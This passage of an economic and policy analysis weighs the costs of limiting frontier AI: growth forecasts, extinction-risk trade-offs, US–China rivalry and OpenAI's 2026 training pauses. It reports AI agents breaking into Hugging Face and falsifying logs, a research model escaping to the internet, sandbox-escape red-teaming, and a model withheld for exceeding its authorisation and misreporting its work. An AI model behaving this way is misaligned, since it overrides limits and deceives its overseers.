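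Finke cites Sytsma's report for the short-term benefits that a treaty might forgo, but most of the benefits it describes would take longer to arrive. In most runs, Agent World's lead starts to widen only after 10 to 15 years. The gains are largest when AI does nearly all the research, and growth barely improves if agents make up less than a quarter of researchers.

Sytsma's assumptions mostly favour Agent World. He assumes that the agents are safe, that they can substitute perfectly for people, and that displacing workers causes no lasting disruption. The results depend most on how many AI workers a given amount of compute can run. His range for this number spans a factor of 1,000, and he calls it highly speculative. Tool World is also stricter than a compute cap, which would permit autonomous agents built on smaller models.

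The table repeats the earlier delay calculation with four of these forecasts, applying American figures to the whole world and assuming ten years of extra growth.

| Forecast | Extra growth, in percentage points a year | Cost of a one-year delay, in trillions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 to 0.15 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Survey median, compared with a 2.0% baseline | 0.5 | 6 |
| Survey's rapid scenario, compared with 2.5% growth | 1 | 12 |
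| Sytsma's median gap between agents and tools | 2.6 | 31 |

The first three rows overstate the cost of a training limit because they are based on the assumption that it would delay everything AI does. This matters most for Acemoglu's forecast, which covers the small share of tasks that companies could soon automate. Existing AI would still be available for most of those tasks under a training limit. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. A government that believes him would see little to lose from a limit, while one that expects explosive growth would see far more to lose, because the most advanced systems would produce most of that growth.

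### Revenue, profits and productivity in 2026

The companies that make frontier models are growing very quickly. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives annualized revenue for the end of July, and Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives it for September. Both rely on unnamed sources, and neither figure is audited or measures a full year of sales. Together, the two figures equal about 0.1% of world output. Revenue may be higher or lower than the value customers get from the models. It also comes from existing models, so a limit on new training wouldn't immediately take it away.

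Customers' profits have changed less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This is roughly what we would expect if weak links limit output, since writing code is only one step in making a product that people want.

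National statistics are harder to interpret. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI's productivity gains had become visible in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that he cited new official figures showing that the country added only 181,000 jobs in 2025 while its economy kept growing. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he also cited growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, and that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

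Official data released on 20 February showed fourth-quarter growth of only 1.4%, held down partly by a government shutdown. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, notes that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950. The gap in 2025 was therefore not unusual. A regularly updated review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, nevertheless concluded in March that the newest data showed signs of gains from AI. Some of the growth could come from building data centres, which adds to GDP before anyone benefits from using them.

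### Data centres that a limit could strand

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A limit on frontier AI could leave some of the new data centres underused, much as an early Kyoto deadline would have forced owners to scrap working power stations. This loss is part of *K*, the cost of switching.

The loss on AI investment would probably be much smaller than the amount invested, because many chips that train models can also run existing ones. Suppose half of the $725 billion was for training runs that a treaty would forbid, and that this half lost 50% of its value. The loss would be about $180 billion. Adding this to the lost output would double-count some of the loss, because a data centre's value depends on the income its owner expects from it.

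More notice of a limit would reduce the loss. Sytsma assumes that computing equipment loses 15% of its value each year, so a data centre's chips would lose more than half their value in five years even without a limit. Companies that believed a limit was coming would also build less, though those that didn't would keep building and then have more reason to lobby against it.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

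The growth forecasts leave out the danger that would lead states to consider a limit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a percentage *g* and has a probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

δ × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. A yearly extinction risk of 1% is then acceptable, because 6% is less than 10%. A risk of 2% is too high, because 12% is more than 10%.

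As people get richer, they value an extra year of life more relative to extra consumption, so *v* rises. How quickly it rises depends on the *curvature of utility*, or how quickly the benefit of additional consumption shrinks, which Jones represents with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, even though the total risk of extinction is one in three. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much people consume. At the same yearly risk, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%.

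In a second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| What AI brings if people survive | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
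| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a large one. This is because the ceiling on wellbeing limits the value of extra consumption more than that of extra years of life. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little extinction risk for the sake of growth, however fast.

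Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but his second model can also be used to evaluate a delay. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, and adopting it carries a 10% risk of extinction. Adoption is worthwhile according to his table, because 10% is well below the 29% cutoff. But waiting a year would be better if it reduced the risk from 10% to about 9.5%, because nearly all the benefits would remain. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to his model. In 2025 its author found an error in the original code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

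### The argument that delay costs lives

Opponents of a pause argue that it would delay cures for people who are ill now. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI eventually halved the death rate, as in Jones's example, each year of delay would mean roughly 30 million deaths that AI could have postponed. For someone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured, it makes no difference whether this is called a harm or, as some supporters of a pause would call it, a forgone benefit.

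The number of lives lost to a delay would be lower if much of the medical progress could happen without frontier models. A training limit could leave researchers free to use specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and new drugs would need clinical trials with or without frontier models. If only a tenth of the progress depended on frontier models, a year's delay would still result in about three million deaths.

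Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so lowering its probability by 0.4 percentage points would save about 30 million lives on average. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore accept a one-year delay if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.4 points. Opponents can accept this reasoning and still reject the delay if they think it would add little safety, or would raise the risk by letting unused compute build up.

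### Who would bear the loss

Frontier AI developers would lose sales of future models but save the cost of training them. Some might gain. When EPA limited CFCs with quotas, existing producers could charge more, and a compute cap might similarly protect today's leading AI companies from newcomers with better models. Or the cap could let competitors catch up with the leaders and push down prices. Users would then get cheaper models but slower improvement.

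Chip makers and investors could lose more from limits on frontier AI. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, earned $89 billion of its $96 billion in revenue from data centres in one quarter of 2026, according to Fortune. It could still sell chips to run existing models, but probably fewer. Investors in AI companies have paid for profits they expect from models that don't exist yet.

Many workers might be better off with a limit. In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth's share of wealth to rise from 71% to 80%. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labor income. If so, much of the forgone output would have gone to people who are already rich, and on Jones's reasoning it would have added little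 to their wellbeing. Acemoglu also notes that some new uses of AI, such as online manipulation, may do more harm than good even though they bring in revenue.

States without frontier AI companies would lose little revenue directly, but the lost growth might still matter a lot to them. Jones's model implies that poorer people should accept more risk for growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Poor countries could therefore object to a limit that rich countries find easy to accept, as China and India objected to limits on ozone-depleting chemicals when they still needed refrigerators.

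The United States and China could also face different economic costs. Acemoglu considers China ahead in using AI in manufacturing and behind in large language models. If he's right, a cap on training would cost the United States more, while China could continue much of its use of AI in manufacturing.

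## The military value of frontier AI and the cost of falling behind

A government willing to accept all the economic losses from a limit on frontier AI could still reject the limit because it feared a rival's armed forces. President Trump takes this view. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports that he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on 21 September 2026 and named China as the main threat.

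### Demonstrated uses and forecasts

The best evidence of military value comes from cyber operations. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. So current models can break into a real company's systems. A military network in wartime would be a harder target because its operators expect attacks, and the incident is weak evidence of how the models would do there.

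Groups linked to governments already use commercial models for intelligence work. The Conversation reports that Google detected groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran using its Gemini model for espionage, hacking and disinformation. Anthropic described five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. These reports show only what people tried to do, because a company can see what someone asked its model but can't easily see whether the answer worked.

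The benefits for planning and logistics are still mostly hopes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous for Major Military Actions’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the United States plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. In logistics, AI could predict which spare parts a fleet will need or reroute fuel after an attack. Companies have similar problems, so ordinary commercial models may do much of this work.

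The largest claims are about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, which nobody has built. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a nearer danger, in which the country with the best model can hack anyone who defends with a weaker one. The attacker might erase people's bank balances, and the victim would have no obvious way to retaliate. But the essay acknowledges that AI could help defenders more than attackers, by finding and fixing weaknesses first.

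The military value of frontier AI is hard to estimate in dollars. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the US Defense Department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is what the department wanted to spend, which may be far more or far less than the military advantage is worth. The value also depends on what AI an adversary has. A model that can break into a network loses most of its military value once the network's owner has a model that can protect it.

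### Why CFCs offer no close parallel

When the United States banned most CFC spray cans, it lost business to Europe, but better spray cans or refrigerators could not give any country a military advantage. Halons did have important military uses, and armed forces kept those uses by drawing on old stocks. Exempting them made no other country less safe, but a military exemption from a limit on frontier AI would permit the uses that rivals fear most.

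The military loss is mostly relative loss, *R*, so it would largely disappear if the rival gave up the same model, while the commercial loss would remain. Each country would also lose some military value that does not depend on its rival, such as better protection against terrorists.

### Whether a lost lead is permanent

In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that the United States can't risk slowing down at all. He relies on Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and so has an interest in the matter. Thiessen writes that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building them faster. With AI, Brose says, a country that falls behind may never catch up. Thiessen argues that the leader will use its better AI to build the next generation sooner.

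The military risk of falling behind rules out a slowdown only if four things are true. China must keep advancing when the United States slows, and the slowdown must last long enough for China to take the lead. China's better models must then keep it ahead for good, and the resulting gap must matter in war.

The third premise is weaker than it sounds. Suppose two countries have equal computing power and one is six months behind. In six months it will have the models the leader has today, and it can use them in the same way to do research. It therefore stays six months behind, however quickly AI improves itself. The difference in capability can still grow. A country six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but less than 2% if it doubles every month.

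Brose is right that self-improving AI could make a short delay dangerous. But a country could still catch up with more computing power or by copying the leader. Chinese companies, with far fewer chips, have stayed within several months of American ones. This is only moderate evidence that a lead isn't permanent, because people did most of the AI research during that time.

The fourth premise is also uncertain. The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a country a decisive or permanent advantage. If so, falling behind would be harmful but reversible. Trump's slogan implies instead that the race has a finish line.

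Another problem for Thiessen is that China is behind now. If a lost lead can never be recovered, China has already lost, and the United States could slow down somewhat without danger as long as it stayed ahead.

### Parrack's compute argument

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October article for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) tries to work out how much room the United States has to pace frontier AI development. He assumes that pacing would be good for safety and considers only its effect on national security. He thinks the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that the research lead of a few months matters less.

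More compute speeds up research because a laboratory can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. The gain is less than proportional, since researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. These two numbers fit a square-root rule:

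relative research speed ≈ √(relative compute)

Under this rule, the American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still have over 40% of its compute left.

The second use of compute is running finished models. With equally good models, the United States could deploy about nine AI workers for every Chinese one, in its economy or its armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the ratio would rise to 17 to 1, because the United States would have 8.5 units of compute left for every 0.5 China had. Parrack writes that this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. That seems right for models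 of similar quality, but if the Chinese model could find weaknesses that the American one couldn't, extra copies of the American one might not help.

Parrack also argues that pacing would avoid damaging setbacks and give American laboratories time to protect themselves against spies. The second argument matters a good deal here, because China could erase a research lead overnight by stealing a model, though it could not steal data centres.

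He considers the objections that China might pool its compute when the United States can't, that export controls on chips might fail, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident.

The objection about pooling is the most serious, because the 3.5-fold advantage is between single laboratories. If China combined four laboratories of the size Parrack assumes, the combined laboratory would have slightly more compute than the leading American one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. It judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. But it expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if the trend continued, which would make pooling less useful to China. The American government could also pool compute, though American companies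 compete fiercely and might resist.

Export controls already have gaps. China rents about a fifth of its AI compute from data centres abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. Enforcement is doubtful, according to the article. If the controls failed and Chinese laboratories doubled their compute, a leading American laboratory's compute advantage would fall to 1.75 to 1, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast under the square-root rule.

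A country that lost the lead by accident could recover if its research were faster. If the United States fell six months behind and its research was 1.9 times as fast as China's, it would gain 0.9 months on China each month and catch up in about seven months. Its weaker models wouldn't prevent this, for the reason given above, unless China reached some decisive capability first. China might also do serious damage during those seven months.

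### How China might respond to an American slowdown

In a discussion of how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Much of the difference comes from *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. In one distillation campaign, people at the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages with Anthropic's models, focusing on software engineering and long tasks.

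The think tank IFP found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even including rented chips. Based on past trends, it estimated that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months without copying, and that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese companies gain more than this from following, because they can also buy last year's training data cheaply, read about methods that American researchers have already tested, and steal secrets.

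One kind of slowdown would limit inputs, such as the compute that American laboratories may use for research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. A sixteenfold compute advantage, or four doublings, corresponds to a 13-month lead without copying, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, that lead would fall to about 10 months. Copying would reduce it to about five months if it still erased half the lead, or to about three if it always erased six and a half months.

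The other kind would let laboratories keep building but make them test new models for longer before release. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or widen. This protects the American lead better than a limit on inputs, but it does less for safety because holding back a public release doesn't make a laboratory's internal models less dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in a test. The American armed forces would also need access to the unreleased models to benefit from a wider gap.

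ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue in either case, though Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily gain it. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

All of these estimates rest on uncertain inputs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of a measure of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1, compared with Parrack's 9 to 1. IFP's 16 to 1 and Parrack's 3.5 to 1 both compare top laboratories but count them differently. The Cipher Brief puts China only two or three months behind, while Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could grow to nine months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the usual figures because American companies often use their best models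 internally before releasing them. These differences matter for a policy that might use up three months of the lead.

The value of copying is just as uncertain and is changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects workarounds. If the safeguards last, China should fall further behind, and the United States could more easily accept a limit on inputs. Longer release delays would then do less to hold China back, because Chinese companies would already be learning less from each release.

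### How a race endangers the racer

So far the case for slowing down has been that a state might lose little by it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state would gain by staying out of a race to superintelligence, because the race would threaten its survival. Restraint would then bring a large own benefit, *b*, in the terms used for ozone and climate.

Katzke and Futerman begin by accepting two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden leap in capability large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. They then describe three dangers that follow from these assumptions.

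If China believed that an American AI project would soon make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. The United States could avoid this risk only if China didn't understand the stakes, couldn't detect the project or thought it could still win the race.

A system strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its maker if the maker lost control of it. The sudden leap that creates the military advantage would leave little time to test the system, and competition would shorten that time further. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would have enormous power over their own country, and Katzke and Futerman think American democracy would probably not survive this.

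They conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it fears the other is racing. States in a trust dilemma mainly need a way to check on each other.

The danger of a pre-emptive attack is the least certain of the three. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme, even though it was the only country with nuclear weapons until the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. Attacking American data centres would risk nuclear war, so a cautious government might prefer to steal the models.

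Katzke and Futerman are also too optimistic about checking compliance, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But in 2026 the companies with the most advanced models also sell models to millions of customers, and they use similar chips to develop models and to run them for customers.

### If a government doubts the danger

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but the result depends heavily on how likely governments think it is. Suppose a state that races while its rival holds back gains 10, and the rival loses 50. If both race, each loses 20. Each racing state has some chance of causing a disaster in which both lose 100, and the chance doubles if both race. The table shows one state's expected payoff with these invented numbers.

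| Chance of disaster from each racer | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 8 | −24 | −52 | Race |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −60 | −70 | Do what the rival does |
| 40% | 0 | −30 | −100 | −90 | Hold back |

At 2%, the state races whatever its rival does, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 10% and 30% it is a trust dilemma. Above 30%, the state should hold back even if its rival doesn't.

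Two governments can estimate the danger differently from the same evidence, and one doubtful government is enough to start a race. If it puts the chance of disaster at 2%, it will race, and a rival that puts the chance at 20% will then race too, even if it would gladly have held back. Stronger evidence of danger could change this, much as the evidence linking CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole raised the expected benefit of a ban.

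Trump seems to be in the first row. He has called fears of AI going rogue overblown, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, while insisting that the winner of the race wins everything. But a government that doubts only the danger of losing control still has to worry about the other two dangers. The more decisive it says AI will be, the more reason it gives China to interfere. A government that expects AI to bring only a modest military advantage has less to fear from China's reaction but also less to lose by coming second.

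### Pacing alone or freezing together

The United States could slow its own AI companies without Chinese consent or inspections. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares American AI to a speedboat and Chinese AI to the water-skier it tows, who slows when the boat does. The comparison is useful for a modest slowdown, but if American companies stopped for a year or two, Chinese companies could pass them, since ChinaTalk estimates that American help cuts their lag by only about half. Slowing only American companies would also leave Americans exposed to accidents in Chinese laboratories.

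Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze in which the United States and China would both stop training and releasing new models until they could ensure that leading AI would stay under human control. If both complied, the relative loss would be close to zero, and the benefit would be larger than from American pacing because neither country would be taking the risk. The economic cost would also be larger, since Parrack's version of pacing lets companies keep improving their models.

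Cheating would be the main danger of a freeze, because a country that secretly kept training could gain the advantage the freeze was meant to rule out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that an agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. If a modest limit meant that cheating could gain China only a month or two, the United States might accept less intrusive inspections than it would for a complete stop.

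A freeze would also keep China in second place. David Bellamy, whose institute in the United Arab Emirates is about six months behind the leading companies, told NPR that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins will dominate the market. China could make the same complaint. The United States might have to offer something in return, as rich countries did when they paid poorer ones to give up CFCs. The obvious offer is access to better chips, but that would reduce the compute advantage that seems to let the United States slow down without losing its lead.

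### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

Chinese officials have called for more international oversight of AI, but did not offer in the statements cited here to slow Chinese development. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in September that the world needed a global framework based on consensus. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman wanted the United Nations to have a central role. In November, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

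Some Chinese commentators see American talk of a slowdown as a way to hold China back. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes one telling China's Global Times that every company wants the others to slow down while it keeps running. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's proposal for pacing came with a call for tighter controls on chip exports to China. European officials were similarly suspicious of American motives in the ozone talks.

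The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and opposes global rules. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The two governments have nevertheless kept talking, and in September they agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said they would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Paul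 Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own companies report incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Such reports could reduce doubt, since each government would learn about the other's accidents as well as its own.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. No written statement from the talks mentioned this. Even if both countries keep to the agreement, it restricts how commanders use AI but lets both countries acquire better models, so it does little to ease the fear of falling behind. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. IFP recommends using the dialogue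 to develop joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

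## What the AI training pauses of 2026 cost

No treaty has yet limited frontier AI, so the closest evidence on the cost of restraint comes from companies that halted some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI halted some of its work twice and then withheld a new model.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in July and August | Smaller-scale training, other research and product work |
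| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Product launches |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and cheaper models |

The first halt followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, on 20 July OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and shut down a service it used for training. It later paused *reinforcement learning*, a training method that uses feedback to improve how a model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also slowed down because early evidence suggested that its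 next model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help, an ability that OpenAI classes as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. At the end of August, it nevertheless reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, after test versions of its models, like OpenAI's, got into other organisations' systems.

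OpenAI's second halt began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that monitoring caught the agent quickly, but it still ran for about two and a half hours. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access barred and announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI counts the pause as 11 days, starting on the day of the incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The full halt may have been shorter, because Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI decided on it the following Friday, hours after disclosing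 that its agents had misbehaved on American government websites.

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, during this second halt. The model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Weeks, staff and money

The two training pauses add up to 25 days. The largest run may have lost more time, but no more than 39 days if the delay began on 20 July. The delay in releasing better models to customers may be shorter, because OpenAI kept running smaller experiments and can give delayed runs more computing power later.

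OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety, though OpenAI's statement doesn't give the number of people who changed jobs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who thought the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million. That cost came from the accident, so OpenAI would have faced it even if it had never paused.

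Some of the work done during the pauses will remain useful. In September OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found ways to escape and reach the internet. The agents also led the company to a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI would have had to fix the weaknesses in its own environments sooner or later, so counting all of this work as a cost of the pause would overstate that cost.

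A better Astra reached customers up to seven weeks late. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the delay reduced sales by 5% over seven weeks, OpenAI lost about $470 million. The 5% is a guess, but even modest lost sales could be many times larger than the cost of investigating the attack.

OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was time to put safety first, without the pressures on a newly public company. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors were still interested. Anthropic was days away from its own listing when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. A rival that lists first may find it easier to raise money, but the pauses were only one of several possible reasons for OpenAI's delay.

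### Why revenue can grow during a costly pause

Rapid growth in OpenAI's revenue during the pauses wouldn't show that the pauses cost nothing. Customers were paying for models OpenAI had already trained, and the company kept launching products. Its list of releases includes GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both during the second halt. A training run that started late in August would affect revenue only when the resulting model went on sale, perhaps months later.

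The company's revenue should be compared with what it would have earned without the pause. Suppose annualised revenue starts at $60 billion and would have grown by 10% a month, but a pause reduces growth to 8%. After six months, annualised revenue is about $95 billion, an increase of more than half, but without the pause it would have been about $106 billion. The company's accounts would show the increase but not the $11 billion shortfall.

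Nobody can observe the higher figure. One way to estimate it would be to compare OpenAI with a similar company that didn't pause, but Anthropic, its closest rival, also halted some work.

### GPT-6.1 Sol as a commercial substitute

OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the new model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, the flagship already on sale, at programming, using a computer and professional work. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. A million tokens of output cost $10 with Sol and $50 with GPT-6 Astra.

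Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, Sol matched Astra on software engineering at about a fifth of the cost and came within 2.1 percentage points of it on computer use at about a seventh of the cost. On scientific work, Sol cost $5.47 a task against Astra's $23.80, but Astra scored highest. OpenAI also reported that Sol followed explicit restrictions more reliably than the previous Sol and never tried to bypass an automated safety reviewer.

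Customers might therefore lose little by using Sol for routine office work and programming, if OpenAI's own tests reflect ordinary use. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI withheld. GPT-6.1 Astra might have been much better at the hardest tasks, where customers are least likely to accept Sol as a substitute.

Sol was also probably not an induced substitute, meaning one created by the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI can hardly have developed Sol overnight, so it must have planned to sell it whether or not it released the new Astra. Sol still reduces the loss from withholding that model.

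The substitute is better for customers than for OpenAI. When a customer moves a job from Astra to Sol, OpenAI receives a fifth as much for the same number of tokens, though Sol is presumably cheaper to run. If a state restrained its AI companies, its citizens might lose very little while the companies lost a good deal and lobbied against the restraint.

### Whether a steadier pace avoids setbacks

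Parrack argues that pacing, a modest form of restraint, may slow the United States little or not at all. He writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by "weeks to months", and that a company that avoided such setbacks might match or beat one that went as fast as it could. He compares this with runners who pace themselves over a long race.

OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The research agents that carried out the attack were running without those safeguards. OpenAI could probably have avoided the first pause by taking more care with research it was going to do anyway.

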